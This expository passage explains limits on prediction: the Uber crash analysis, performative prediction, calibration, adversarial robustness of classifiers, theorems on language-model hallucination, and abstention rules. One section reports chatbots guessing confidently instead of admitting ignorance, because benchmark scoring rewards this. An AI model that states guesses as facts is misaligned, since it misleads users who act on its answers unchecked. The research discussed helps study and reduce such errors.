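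| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
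| 1.5 | Other | Not moving; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Unlike in the cancer scan, the right class was on the list, but the design had left out a combination of familiar things, a person on foot with a bicycle in the middle of the road. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

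The software also had a label for unknown objects and used it repeatedly, but detecting an unknown object makes a system safer only if the system then responds appropriately. This software treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that the woman was steadily crossing the road. A program that kept those positions could have predicted the danger without identifying the object.

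The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms. The software then began to slow the car gradually, since it was designed not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her, not the classification failure. It said an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided the collision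 in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changes. The company told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). However, its engineers already knew exactly which case the software had to handle when they made the change.

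## What if the world reacts to the predictor?

In most of the examples so far, the forecast had no effect on the outcome. A tumour stays the same whatever label a program gives the scan. But people can hear a forecast and act on it. Suppose a program announces every morning whether Anna will go to work by car or by train, and Anna always takes the other. The program is wrong every day, however much it knows about her.

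Anna can do this to any deterministic program, meaning one whose answer follows entirely from its method and its data. Her choice isn't random, though. A neighbour who hears the announcement can predict her perfectly, so the Bayes error is zero for the neighbour. The program has the same information before it makes the announcement, but this doesn't help, because Anna will make either answer, "car" or "train", false once she hears it.

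The program could solve the problem by keeping its forecast secret until the evening. Picking the forecast at random helps only if Anna has to choose before the program picks. If the program then uses a fair coin, it will be right half the time, even if she knows the odds. With any other odds, she could choose the less likely answer and make the program wrong more than half the time.

### Calibration against an opponent

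A forecaster who gives probabilities might hope at least to be calibrated, so that it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) showed that a forecaster who consistently follows the rules of probability must expect to be calibrated in the long run. Dawid doubted that any such forecaster would be calibrated whatever the outcomes turned out to be, but he didn't rule it out.

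Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no forecasting system can guarantee that its forecasts will match the observed frequencies. The argument uses an imaginary opponent who controls the weather. If the forecast is 50% or less, the opponent sets the chance of rain 50 percentage points higher. If the forecast is above 50%, the opponent sets the chance of rain to 100% minus the forecast. It then rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 30% of the days with a 70% forecast, and no forecast matches its frequency. In a published comment, Dawid described a simpler opponent, who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so that every forecast misses the outcome by at least 50 points.

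Both opponents need to know the forecast before they act. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who can randomize can get as close to perfect calibration as desired on any sequence of weather. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) explains that the opponent may know the forecaster's method, full record, and everything else except the random draw.

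One such method sorts forecasts into bands, such as 40–50% and 50–60%, and records how often it has rained after forecasts in each band. If some band's record is accurate, the forecaster uses that band again. Otherwise, every band's record is wrong in one direction or the other. It can't have rained too rarely for the lowest band or too often for the highest, so there must be two neighbouring bands where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the upper one.

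The forecaster chooses at random between those two bands. Rain makes the lower band's record worse and the upper band's better, and a dry day does the reverse. With suitable odds, the expected harm and benefit cancel whatever the opponent does, so the total error grows more slowly than the number of days. Narrower bands bring the forecasts closer to the true frequencies. But Gupta and Ramdas prove that, in general, the calibration error beyond a chosen tolerance can't shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of days, so making it ten times smaller takes at least a hundred times as many days.

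The forecaster becomes calibrated without learning anything about the weather, so the forecasts may be no more useful than the constant 30% forecasts from the first section. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two calibrated forecasters in a town where it rains every other day. One is always right and the other always says 50%, and their Brier scores, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, are 0 and 0.25. The score splits into two parts:

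Brier score = calibration error + variation among days with the same forecast.

Randomizing can bring the first part close to zero, but it doesn't reduce the second. Against Dawid's opponent, a forecaster can do no better than give forecasts near 50%, and anyone who used those forecasts to decide whether to carry an umbrella would be wrong at least half the time.

### Predictions that change what they predict

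Anna is an extreme case, since most people who react to a forecast aren't trying to refute it. A bank that thinks a borrower is risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Unlike drift that happens regardless of the predictor, this kind of change depends on which model the developers choose.

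In their framework, each model θ has its own distribution D(θ), which describes the cases that occur once the model is in use. There are then two different senses in which a model can be the best:

- A model is **stable** if it has the lowest loss on the distribution that it produces itself. Retraining on the new data gives the same model again.
- A model is **optimal** if no other model would have a lower loss on the distribution which that other model would produce.

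Suppose all of a bank's applicants look alike, and the bank gives them all the same forecast. If it forecasts no risk and charges the lowest rate, 10% of them default. Each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the rate enough to add half a point to the true risk, so

true risk = 10% + 0.5 × forecast.

The bank starts with a forecast of 0%, sees 10% of borrowers default and raises its forecast to 10%. Then 15% default, so it raises the forecast to 15%, then to 17.5%, and so on towards 20%. A forecast of 20% is stable because it produces a default rate of exactly 20%. The optimal forecast, however, is 0%, which gives an average squared error of 0.10, compared with 0.16 at the stable point. If the bank had to make a yes-or-no prediction about whether each borrower would default, it would predict repayment in both cases and be wrong about 20% of borrowers at the stable point and 10%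 at the optimum.

The optimal forecast is false, since some borrowers do default. It has a lower error because it keeps rates low, which makes borrowers more predictable. The bank might still earn less, as the error doesn't measure profit. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example with a biased coin. Exaggerating the bias is optimal there because it makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

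They also prove when repeated retraining converges. Let ε be the sensitivity, which is how far the distribution moves for each unit of change in the model. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss, and let β limit how quickly its slope can change as the model or the data change. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the lending example, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. The bank's ε is 0.5, and each round halves the distance. The optimal and stable models are also close together when the reaction is weak, provided the loss has enough curvature and doesn't change too abruptly with the data.

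If the reaction is too strong, retraining can make the forecasts cycle without ever settling. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app forecasts a jam, so that the true chance of a jam is 100% minus the forecast. A forecast of 30% leads to jams on 70% of days, so the retrained app forecasts 70%, which leads to jams on 30% of days. A forecast of 50% would be stable, but the app never reaches it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a remedy that discourages large changes between versions. If the app moved only halfway to its new estimate each time, it would go from 30% to 50%. No such remedy would work for the program that predicts Anna, because no forecast about her is stable.

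*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports a more general result for methods that keep updating as examples arrive. These methods converge to stability if their average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Where no single model is stable, the stable outcome is presumably a random mixture of models.

Stability can still be a poor result, as variations on the lending example show:

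| True risk of default | Stable forecast | Borrowers misjudged there | Optimal forecast | Borrowers misjudged there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% + 0.5 × forecast | 20% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 20% + 0.6 × forecast | 50% | 50% | 0% or 100% | 20% |
| 10% + 0.9 × forecast | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the second row, retraining leads the bank to the worst forecast it could make. Any other forecast would move the true risk away from 50% and make borrowers easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can lead to the worst forecast when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, and the 0.6 here is in that range.

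In the last row, the bank's forecasts become error-free. Each round of retraining raises the predicted default rate and the interest rate, until the bank predicts that everyone will default and everyone does. At the lowest interest rate, 90% of the same borrowers would have repaid. No real bank would keep lending at such rates, but milder versions are plausible, and the forecasts would look excellent in the bank's own records. If a model's predictions affect how others treat people, a low error rate is weak evidence that the predictions reflect something about the people themselves.

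Applicants can also react by changing the information the bank sees. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with real credit data. In their simulation, applicants could get a better score by altering some of their details (the inputs), such as the number of open credit lines, but this did not change whether they would repay (the label).

### Opponents who alter the inputs

An applicant who games a credit score wants a loan, and any error by the bank is a side effect. Some opponents want the error itself, such as a spammer who rewords a message until a filter lets it through. To measure how well a classifier *f* withstands them, researchers set a limit *r* on how far an opponent may alter each input, and count a case as an error if any permitted alteration would make the classifier wrong:

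robust error of *f* = P(*f*(x′) ≠ Y for some x′ within *r* of X).

Robust error is never lower than the ordinary error rate, because the opponent may leave the input alone. It can be much higher. A mistake on an input with probability zero adds nothing to the ordinary error rate, but an opponent can find that input and use it every time.

In the blood clinic, where healthy patients' values centre on 0 and diseased patients' on 2, the Bayes error is 15.9%. A saboteur who can change each reading by up to 0.5 can move every healthy patient's value above 0.5 over the cut-off at 1, and every diseased patient's value below 1.5 under it, which raises the error to 30.9%. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that no other rule does better against this saboteur. If the saboteur can change readings by up to 1, the lowest possible error is 50%,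 the same as guessing.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, explain such limits by pairing up cases. A saboteur who can shift a reading by up to 0.5 can turn both a healthy patient's 0.8 and a diseased patient's 1.6 into 1.2. Any rule must then give both patients the same label, so it is wrong about one of them. This can happen even when the Bayes error is zero. If every healthy patient had a reading of 0 and every diseased patient a reading of 0.8, a cut-off between them would make no mistakes without a saboteur, but a saboteur could move every reading to 0.4 and make the two groups indistinguishable.

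Their theory also shows why making a predictor more robust can make it less accurate. Suppose the clinic has its usual measurement and 900 much weaker ones, whose averages differ by only 0.2 between the two groups. Each measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the saboteur can change each one by up to 0.1.

| Rule | Error with no saboteur | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
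| Best use of all 901 measurements | 0.08% | 39% |
| Strong measurement only | 15.9% | 18.4% |

The weak measurements are very informative together, but the saboteur can shift each one just enough to erase the difference between the groups. The most robust rule ignores them, so it makes about 200 times as many mistakes on unaltered cases. An image classifier that relies on faint patterns across thousands of pixels could be vulnerable in the same way.

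### How robust are image classifiers?

Researchers have studied this most on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The usual limit allows each colour value of each pixel to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people often can't see. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary images had a robust accuracy of 0%, meaning that every test image had a permitted alteration that made the network wrong.

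Overlap between the classes probably doesn't explain this. Bhagoji and colleagues compared 2,000 training images from each of two classes and found them very well separated under this kind of limit, so the opponent could rarely make images from different classes identical. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that networks include far too many images in each class. The images that a standard network confidently calls "cat" vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, whereas real images of a class vary in only about 10 to 20, so almost any image is close to one that the network would call a cat. Across 18 networks, those with narrower classes were more robust. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that narrowing the classes would be enough to make a network robust.

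The main defence is to train networks on altered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% this way in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They predicted from many smaller training runs that further scaling would raise robust accuracy slowly, levelling off near 90% even with unlimited data and computing. Matching their estimate for people would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips of the time.

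To find out why accuracy should level off below 100%, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images that their best network had misclassified. On average, they classified 64% of these correctly. If they had also classified correctly all the images the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The researchers judged that 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed the original object, and that some clearly showed a different one. For example, alterations meant to make the network classify a horse as a deer sometimes made the image look like a deer to people too.

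The recorded labels for those images are arguably wrong, so a classifier that matched them would be making a mistake. Excluding those images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The estimate for people is based on only three people, all members of the research team. The alterations were also designed to fool the network, so the test doesn't show how well people would handle alterations designed to fool them. Still, the results suggest that much of the predicted 10% floor comes from the definition of robust error, which assumes that no permitted alteration changes the right answer.

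Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 robust models in a public catalogue, and the most robust of the 98 tested under this CIFAR-10 limit scored 75.28%. That model uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a technique applied after training to make networks more robust. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 30 robust models averaged 46.69% under a limit half as large. These figures may be too high, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, because testers can't try every permitted alteration. They use a standard set of search methods, and a better method might find errors that these miss.

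Robust models also do worse on ordinary images. Bunzel compared them with standard models of the same design and found their accuracy was 4 to 14 percentage points lower on average, depending on the test. The most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best standard model. If the standard model fails on every altered image, as the one Salvatore and colleagues tested did, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when opponents alter more than about 7% of the images.

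## Must language models state falsehoods?

Language models can make mistakes even without an opponent. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. People often claim that hallucinations are inevitable, and several theorems seem to support this claim.

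### How writing relates to classifying

The results about classifiers don't apply directly to language models, which write text instead of choosing from a short list of labels. Kalai and colleagues connect the two kinds of system. A base model is a language model that has been through pretraining, the stage in which it learns to imitate a large body of text. It assigns a probability to every possible text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. If each text is a single plausible statement, either valid or false, the model's error rate is the total probability it gives to false statements.

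Now consider a classifier that has to tell valid statements from false ones. Half of its test cases come from real text, which contains only valid statements in this theory, and half are false statements picked at random. Any base model can do this job if it accepts a statement whenever the model's probability for it is above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of false statements. With *V* for the number of valid ones, Kalai and colleagues prove that

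model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − *V*/*E* − δ.

The term δ measures the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements below the threshold of 1/*E* and their total probability in real text. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/*E* and will sometimes write it. If the classifier rejects valid statements, those statements are below the threshold. They have some total probability in real text, and when δ is zero the model gives the same total to everything below the threshold. The valid statements there can receive at most 1/*E* each, or *V*/*E* altogether, so the rest must go to false ones. The factor of 2 appears because valid and false statements each make up half of the classifier's test.

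### Birthdays that appear once

Suppose a large collection of texts gives the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally often, and the training data are a random sample of 1,600 of these statements. By chance, about 200 people never appear in the sample. The model learns the other 800 birthdays. It has seen the 200 missing names elsewhere, but a person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so it gives all 365 dates equal probability for each of them.

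There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 false ones. Each date for an unlearned person has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects all these dates, including the 200 correct ones. It therefore misclassifies 20% of the valid half of its test, for an overall error rate of 10%. Here δ is zero, so the model's error rate must be at least 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. Its actual error rate is 19.9%, because a random date is right once in 365 tries.

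A developer can't count the birthdays missing from the training data without knowing them, but can count the people who appear exactly once. In this example there are about 320 of them among 1,600 statements, which is also 20%, as the Good–Turing estimate predicts. Kalai and colleagues prove a version for models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". If each question has a random answer unrelated to the others, then with 99% probability

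error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *E* is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and the singleton rate is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by *N*. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates per person and a singleton rate of 20%, the lower bound is 18% minus δ. The paper also shows that some model with a δ of zero can have an error rate of at most about 20.1%, so the bound is nearly exact for large samples.

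This error rate applies when users ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often, but users who ask mostly about obscure people would see more errors than the bound suggests.

The singleton argument first appeared in an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not consider questions or "I don't know" answers. It also used "hallucination" in an unusual sense. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, that framework treats as fact anything the source of the training texts might contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks.

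A better model can remove the causes of some errors. An old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because it has no access to the "she" or "he" at the start of the sentence. Kalai and colleagues show that if both are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, partly because it receives the word in chunks of several letters. A related model that reasons at length spelled the word out and counted correctly.

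### What calibration means in the theorem

δ is defined over the statements to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. It is the difference between their share of real text and their share of the model's own output. The two shares should match. In the birthday example both are 80%, so δ is zero.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it minimizes log loss on real text. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 80% of real text but 90% of the model's output. Scaling their probabilities down to a total of 80%, and those of the other statements up to 20%, would lower the average log loss by 0.044. If training could easily make this adjustment, the model would not stay at 90%.

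A model can avoid the errors implied by the bound if its output doesn't match the frequencies of statements in real text. If it writes only the 800 birthdays it has learned, it never makes a mistake. Those statements then make up 100% of its output but 80% of real text, so δ is 20% and the bound falls below zero. But real text will sometimes give one of the other 200 birthdays. The model assigns that statement a probability of zero, which makes its log loss infinite, so pretraining favours a model that guesses.

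Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Developers train a base model further to make it a useful chatbot, and this post-training needn't keep the model calibrated. GPT-4, for instance, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers.

The calibration that forces errors here is a match between two bodies of text, whereas a weather forecaster is calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often it rains. Suppose a chatbot said "I'm 90% sure" only when it was right nine times in ten, and declined all other questions. It would be perfectly calibrated in the forecaster's sense, and the theorem would not imply that it must invent birthdays.

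### A truth built to contradict every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a very different argument, which doesn't depend on training data or probabilities. They treat a language model as a program that gives an answer to every question, and the truth as a function that assigns each question one correct answer. A program could in principle list all the models that run within certain time limits, including every stage in the training of each one. The truth can then be chosen to contradict them all:

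| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The correct answer to each question is the opposite of the answer given by the model with the same number, so every model on the list is wrong at least once, however long the list. A program can compute the correct answers, for example by running model 5 on question 5 and reversing its answer, but that program isn't on the list.

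With more than two possible answers, a model can make infinitely many errors. If the correct answer to question 100 differs from the answers of the first 100 models in a list, and every other question follows the same pattern, then model 7 is wrong about question 7 and every later one. Since the list may contain a single model, Xu and colleagues conclude that for every computable model there is some computable truth about which it makes infinitely many mistakes.

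Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this theorem shows that every method fails on some problem. The proof builds that problem from the model's own answers, so the theorem doesn't show that any model is wrong about the actual world. A different model might get every answer right on the same problem.

A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, halving each time. A model that is right about the first thirty questions and wrong about all the rest would have an error rate of about one in a billion. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title.

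For some problems, no program can answer every case correctly, even when the correct answers aren't invented. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that any model that always answers yes or no is wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues conclude from such arguments that hallucination-free models are "mathematically impossible".

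The halting proof covers only models that must answer yes or no, so it doesn't show that all language models must state falsehoods. When asked whether a program will finish, a model with access to a computer could run it for an hour, answer yes if it finishes, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would leave many questions unanswered but never state a falsehood. Xu and colleagues accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition counts any answer other than the correct one as a hallucination. They also say that their theorem about single models doesn't apply to models that use search engines or databases, which supply information beyond the training examples.

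### Missing context

A question can also be unanswerable because it leaves out necessary information. The missing information lowers Majumdar's reliability ceiling, the share of the uncertainty that the input resolves. Suppose a user asks when the pharmacy closes, and knowing the user's town narrows eight equally likely closing times to two. The input then resolves two of the three bits of uncertainty, so the ceiling is 67%.

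Majumdar divides the missing part in two:

1 − ceiling = resolvable gap + subjective gap.

More information could close the resolvable gap, but nothing can close the subjective gap, because it comes from matters such as taste that have no fixed answer. The pharmacy question has only a resolvable gap. If the chatbot retrieves the right branch's web page, that removes the last bit of uncertainty and the ceiling rises to 100%.

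Retrieval raises the ceiling by the information it adds about the answer, divided by the original uncertainty. Suppose the chatbot finds only an old notice, which changes the odds between the two closing times from 1:1 to 9:1. The notice adds 0.53 bits, so the ceiling rises from 67% to 84%. Majumdar proves that more context never lowers the ceiling, and that relevant context raises it by at most the resolvable gap.

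The ceiling is a share of information, not an accuracy rate. With a ceiling of 67%, the best guess about the pharmacy's closing time is right half the time, and with a ceiling of 84% it is right 90% of the time. Even with a low ceiling, the chatbot could avoid saying anything false by giving both closing times or asking which branch the user means. With a high ceiling, it may still misread the page it retrieves, and looking things up wouldn't have helped DeepSeek-V3 count letters.

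Longer answers have more opportunities for error. Majumdar proves that if every step of an answer carries at least a fixed chance of a fatal error, the chance of an acceptable answer falls exponentially with length. A biography with 50 statements, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, has about a 61% chance of being entirely correct. But the proof assumes that later text never repairs an earlier mistake. Models that reason before answering can sometimes correct their errors, so their accuracy may fall more slowly.

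### Why chatbots guess when they could decline

Chatbots could avoid falsehoods by declining to answer more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage training them to do so. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined used this kind of scoring. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 60 if it declines the other 40 and about 70 if it guesses, but guessing adds about 30 false answers.

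They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *c* can then expect

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points for answering, which is positive exactly when *c* is above *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. The model that guesses would score about −200, while the one that declines would still score 60. Because the question states the target, a model can answer more freely when mistakes are cheap.

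This argument shows that developers have an incentive to produce models that guess, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing the incentive causes. Developers could also train models to decline to answer questions, regardless of what the popular tests reward, and some evidently have.

### How often current models guess

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a test of factual recall that penalizes wrong answers, and made the same complaint about ordinary scoring as Kalai and colleagues (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the 40 models in the early results, 53%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. But when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know.

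This second figure is what the company calls the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers the current version of the test, defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. In November, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The company treats these wrong answers as guesses, although some may be mistakes that a model learned as facts.

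The rate leaves out all the questions a model answers correctly, so 59% isn't the share of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers that are false. If it answered 60% of the questions correctly, it would be wrong on about 24% of all the questions, and if it answered 90% correctly, it would be wrong on about 6%. A program that always declined to answer would have a rate of 0% and an accuracy of 0%.

Readers can work out the shares for some models from the test's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The third-highest net score was 46, and Argon isn't in the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly.

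| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | At most 49% | 2% to 4% | At least 49% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, had the highest accuracy but gave several times as many wrong answers as either Gemini model. Someone who can easily check answers might prefer it, but someone who will act on them unchecked would probably be better off with Argon, even though it doesn't fully answer about half or more of the questions.

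Guessing can fall without a similar gain in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's guessing rate had dropped from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The 51% isn't comparable with the later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

Comparisons between different tests are even less safe. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and, hours later, 2%. Rates so far below 51% must come from a different measure, but readers couldn't tell that from the term "hallucination rate" alone.

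### Is hallucination inevitable?

The popular claim that language models must state falsehoods is true of any system that must answer every question, because it will have to guess some people's birthdays and will be wrong about whether some programs finish. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build with a calculator, a database of answers to settled questions such as the chemical symbol for gold, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else.

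Of the theorems, theirs best supports a claim about real models because it ties the error rate to something measurable in the training data. It explains why models that imitate text invent facts, but it stops applying once post-training teaches them to decline to answer. Xu and colleagues rule out a model that would be correct under every possible truth, but nobody needs such a model. Majumdar sets a limit on what a model can answer from a given input, and developers can often raise that limit for factual questions.

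None of this makes a broadly useful system free of falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or lose the ability to produce some valid text. The database with a calculator is an extreme case of that loss. Chatbots such as Argon lose less, but Argon still answers at least about 2% of the questions wrongly. No theorem discussed here makes those errors unavoidable, but a model that has learned a common misconception from its training data may have nothing to indicate that it should decline to answer.

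## Can a system avoid errors by abstaining or by checking its answers?

A system that may decline to answer needs a rule for when to do so. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a classifier that knows the exact probability of each class. Suppose a mistake costs 1 and declining costs *c*, perhaps the price of a further test. Answering with the more probable class costs, on average, the probability that this class is wrong. The classifier should therefore answer when that probability is below *c* and decline when it is above. For two classes and a *c* below one half, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule in terms of η(x), the probability of class 1:

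- answer "1" if η(x) is above 1 − *c*
- answer "0" if η(x) is below *c*
- otherwise decline.

In the blood clinic, where healthy patients' readings centre on 0 and diseased patients' on 2, the best classifier that always answers is wrong 15.9% of the time. If a further test costs a hundredth as much as a mistake, the clinic should answer only when one class has a probability of at least 99%, which happens for readings below −1.3 or above 3.3.

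| Probability required | Answer rate | Error rate among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 15.9% |
| 80% | 66.6% | 6.8% |
| 90% | 47.9% | 3.7% |
| 99% | 9.8% | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.06% |

With the 99% rule, the clinic gives answers for 977 of every 10,000 patients, and about 5 of those answers are wrong. It avoids about 1,580 mistakes but also withholds about 7,440 correct answers.

No threshold brings the error rate to zero, because every reading occurs in both groups. A threshold could eliminate errors if the two groups' readings overlapped only partly. For example, if healthy readings were spread evenly from 0 to 2 and diseased readings from 1 to 3, a clinic that gave no diagnosis for readings between 1 and 2 would correctly diagnose the other half of its patients.

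A clinic that can't compare the cost of a test with the harm of a mistake could instead set the highest error rate it will accept among its answers, or the lowest share of cases it will answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the same strategy is optimal whether the clinic weighs cost against harm or sets either limit. The strategy uses the Bayes classifier and declines the cases where that classifier is most likely to be wrong, choosing at random if necessary for cases exactly on the threshold. If the clinic wants at most 1% of its answers to be wrong, it can answer whenever one class has a probability of at least 97.8%, because the many safer cases make up for the borderline ones. It then answers 18.5% of cases.

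### Why real systems abstain less well

Trained models only estimate the probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This could help, for example, if a model is overconfident about pneumonia but not about tuberculosis.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that declines exactly the cases it would get wrong. With ideal abstention, a classifier that is right about 84.1% of patients, like the clinic's, could answer for 84.1% of them without a mistake. At that answer rate, the clinic's best rule is still wrong in 10.9% of its answers, entirely because the curves overlap. Trained models also fall short because they use too narrow a family of rules, learn from small samples, face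 distribution shift and rank cases poorly, giving some wrong answers higher confidence than some right ones.

Recalibration does little to fix a poor ranking of cases by confidence. If a model assigns 99% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time, developers can correct the number. But if the correction keeps all the cases in the same order, the model will still abstain on the same cases first. Rabanser and Papernot found that only methods that use more information about each case improved the order much.

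Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, measured how well abstention works for language models. They trained a small classifier to estimate, from a model's internal activity, how likely each answer was to be correct, and withheld the answers with the lowest estimates. The table gives results for one model, Qwen3-8B, on two sets of factual questions, one of which, PopQA, includes many obscure subjects.

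| Questions | Answer rate | Error rate among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 79% | 14.8% |
| TriviaQA | 60% | 5.8% |
| TriviaQA | 46% | 3.1% |
| PopQA | 41% | 46.3% |
| PopQA | 25% | 31.0% |
| PopQA | 19% | 24.0% |

On PopQA, Qwen3-8B withheld four fifths of its answers and still got about a quarter of the rest wrong. It is a small model, and the largest ones would probably do better.

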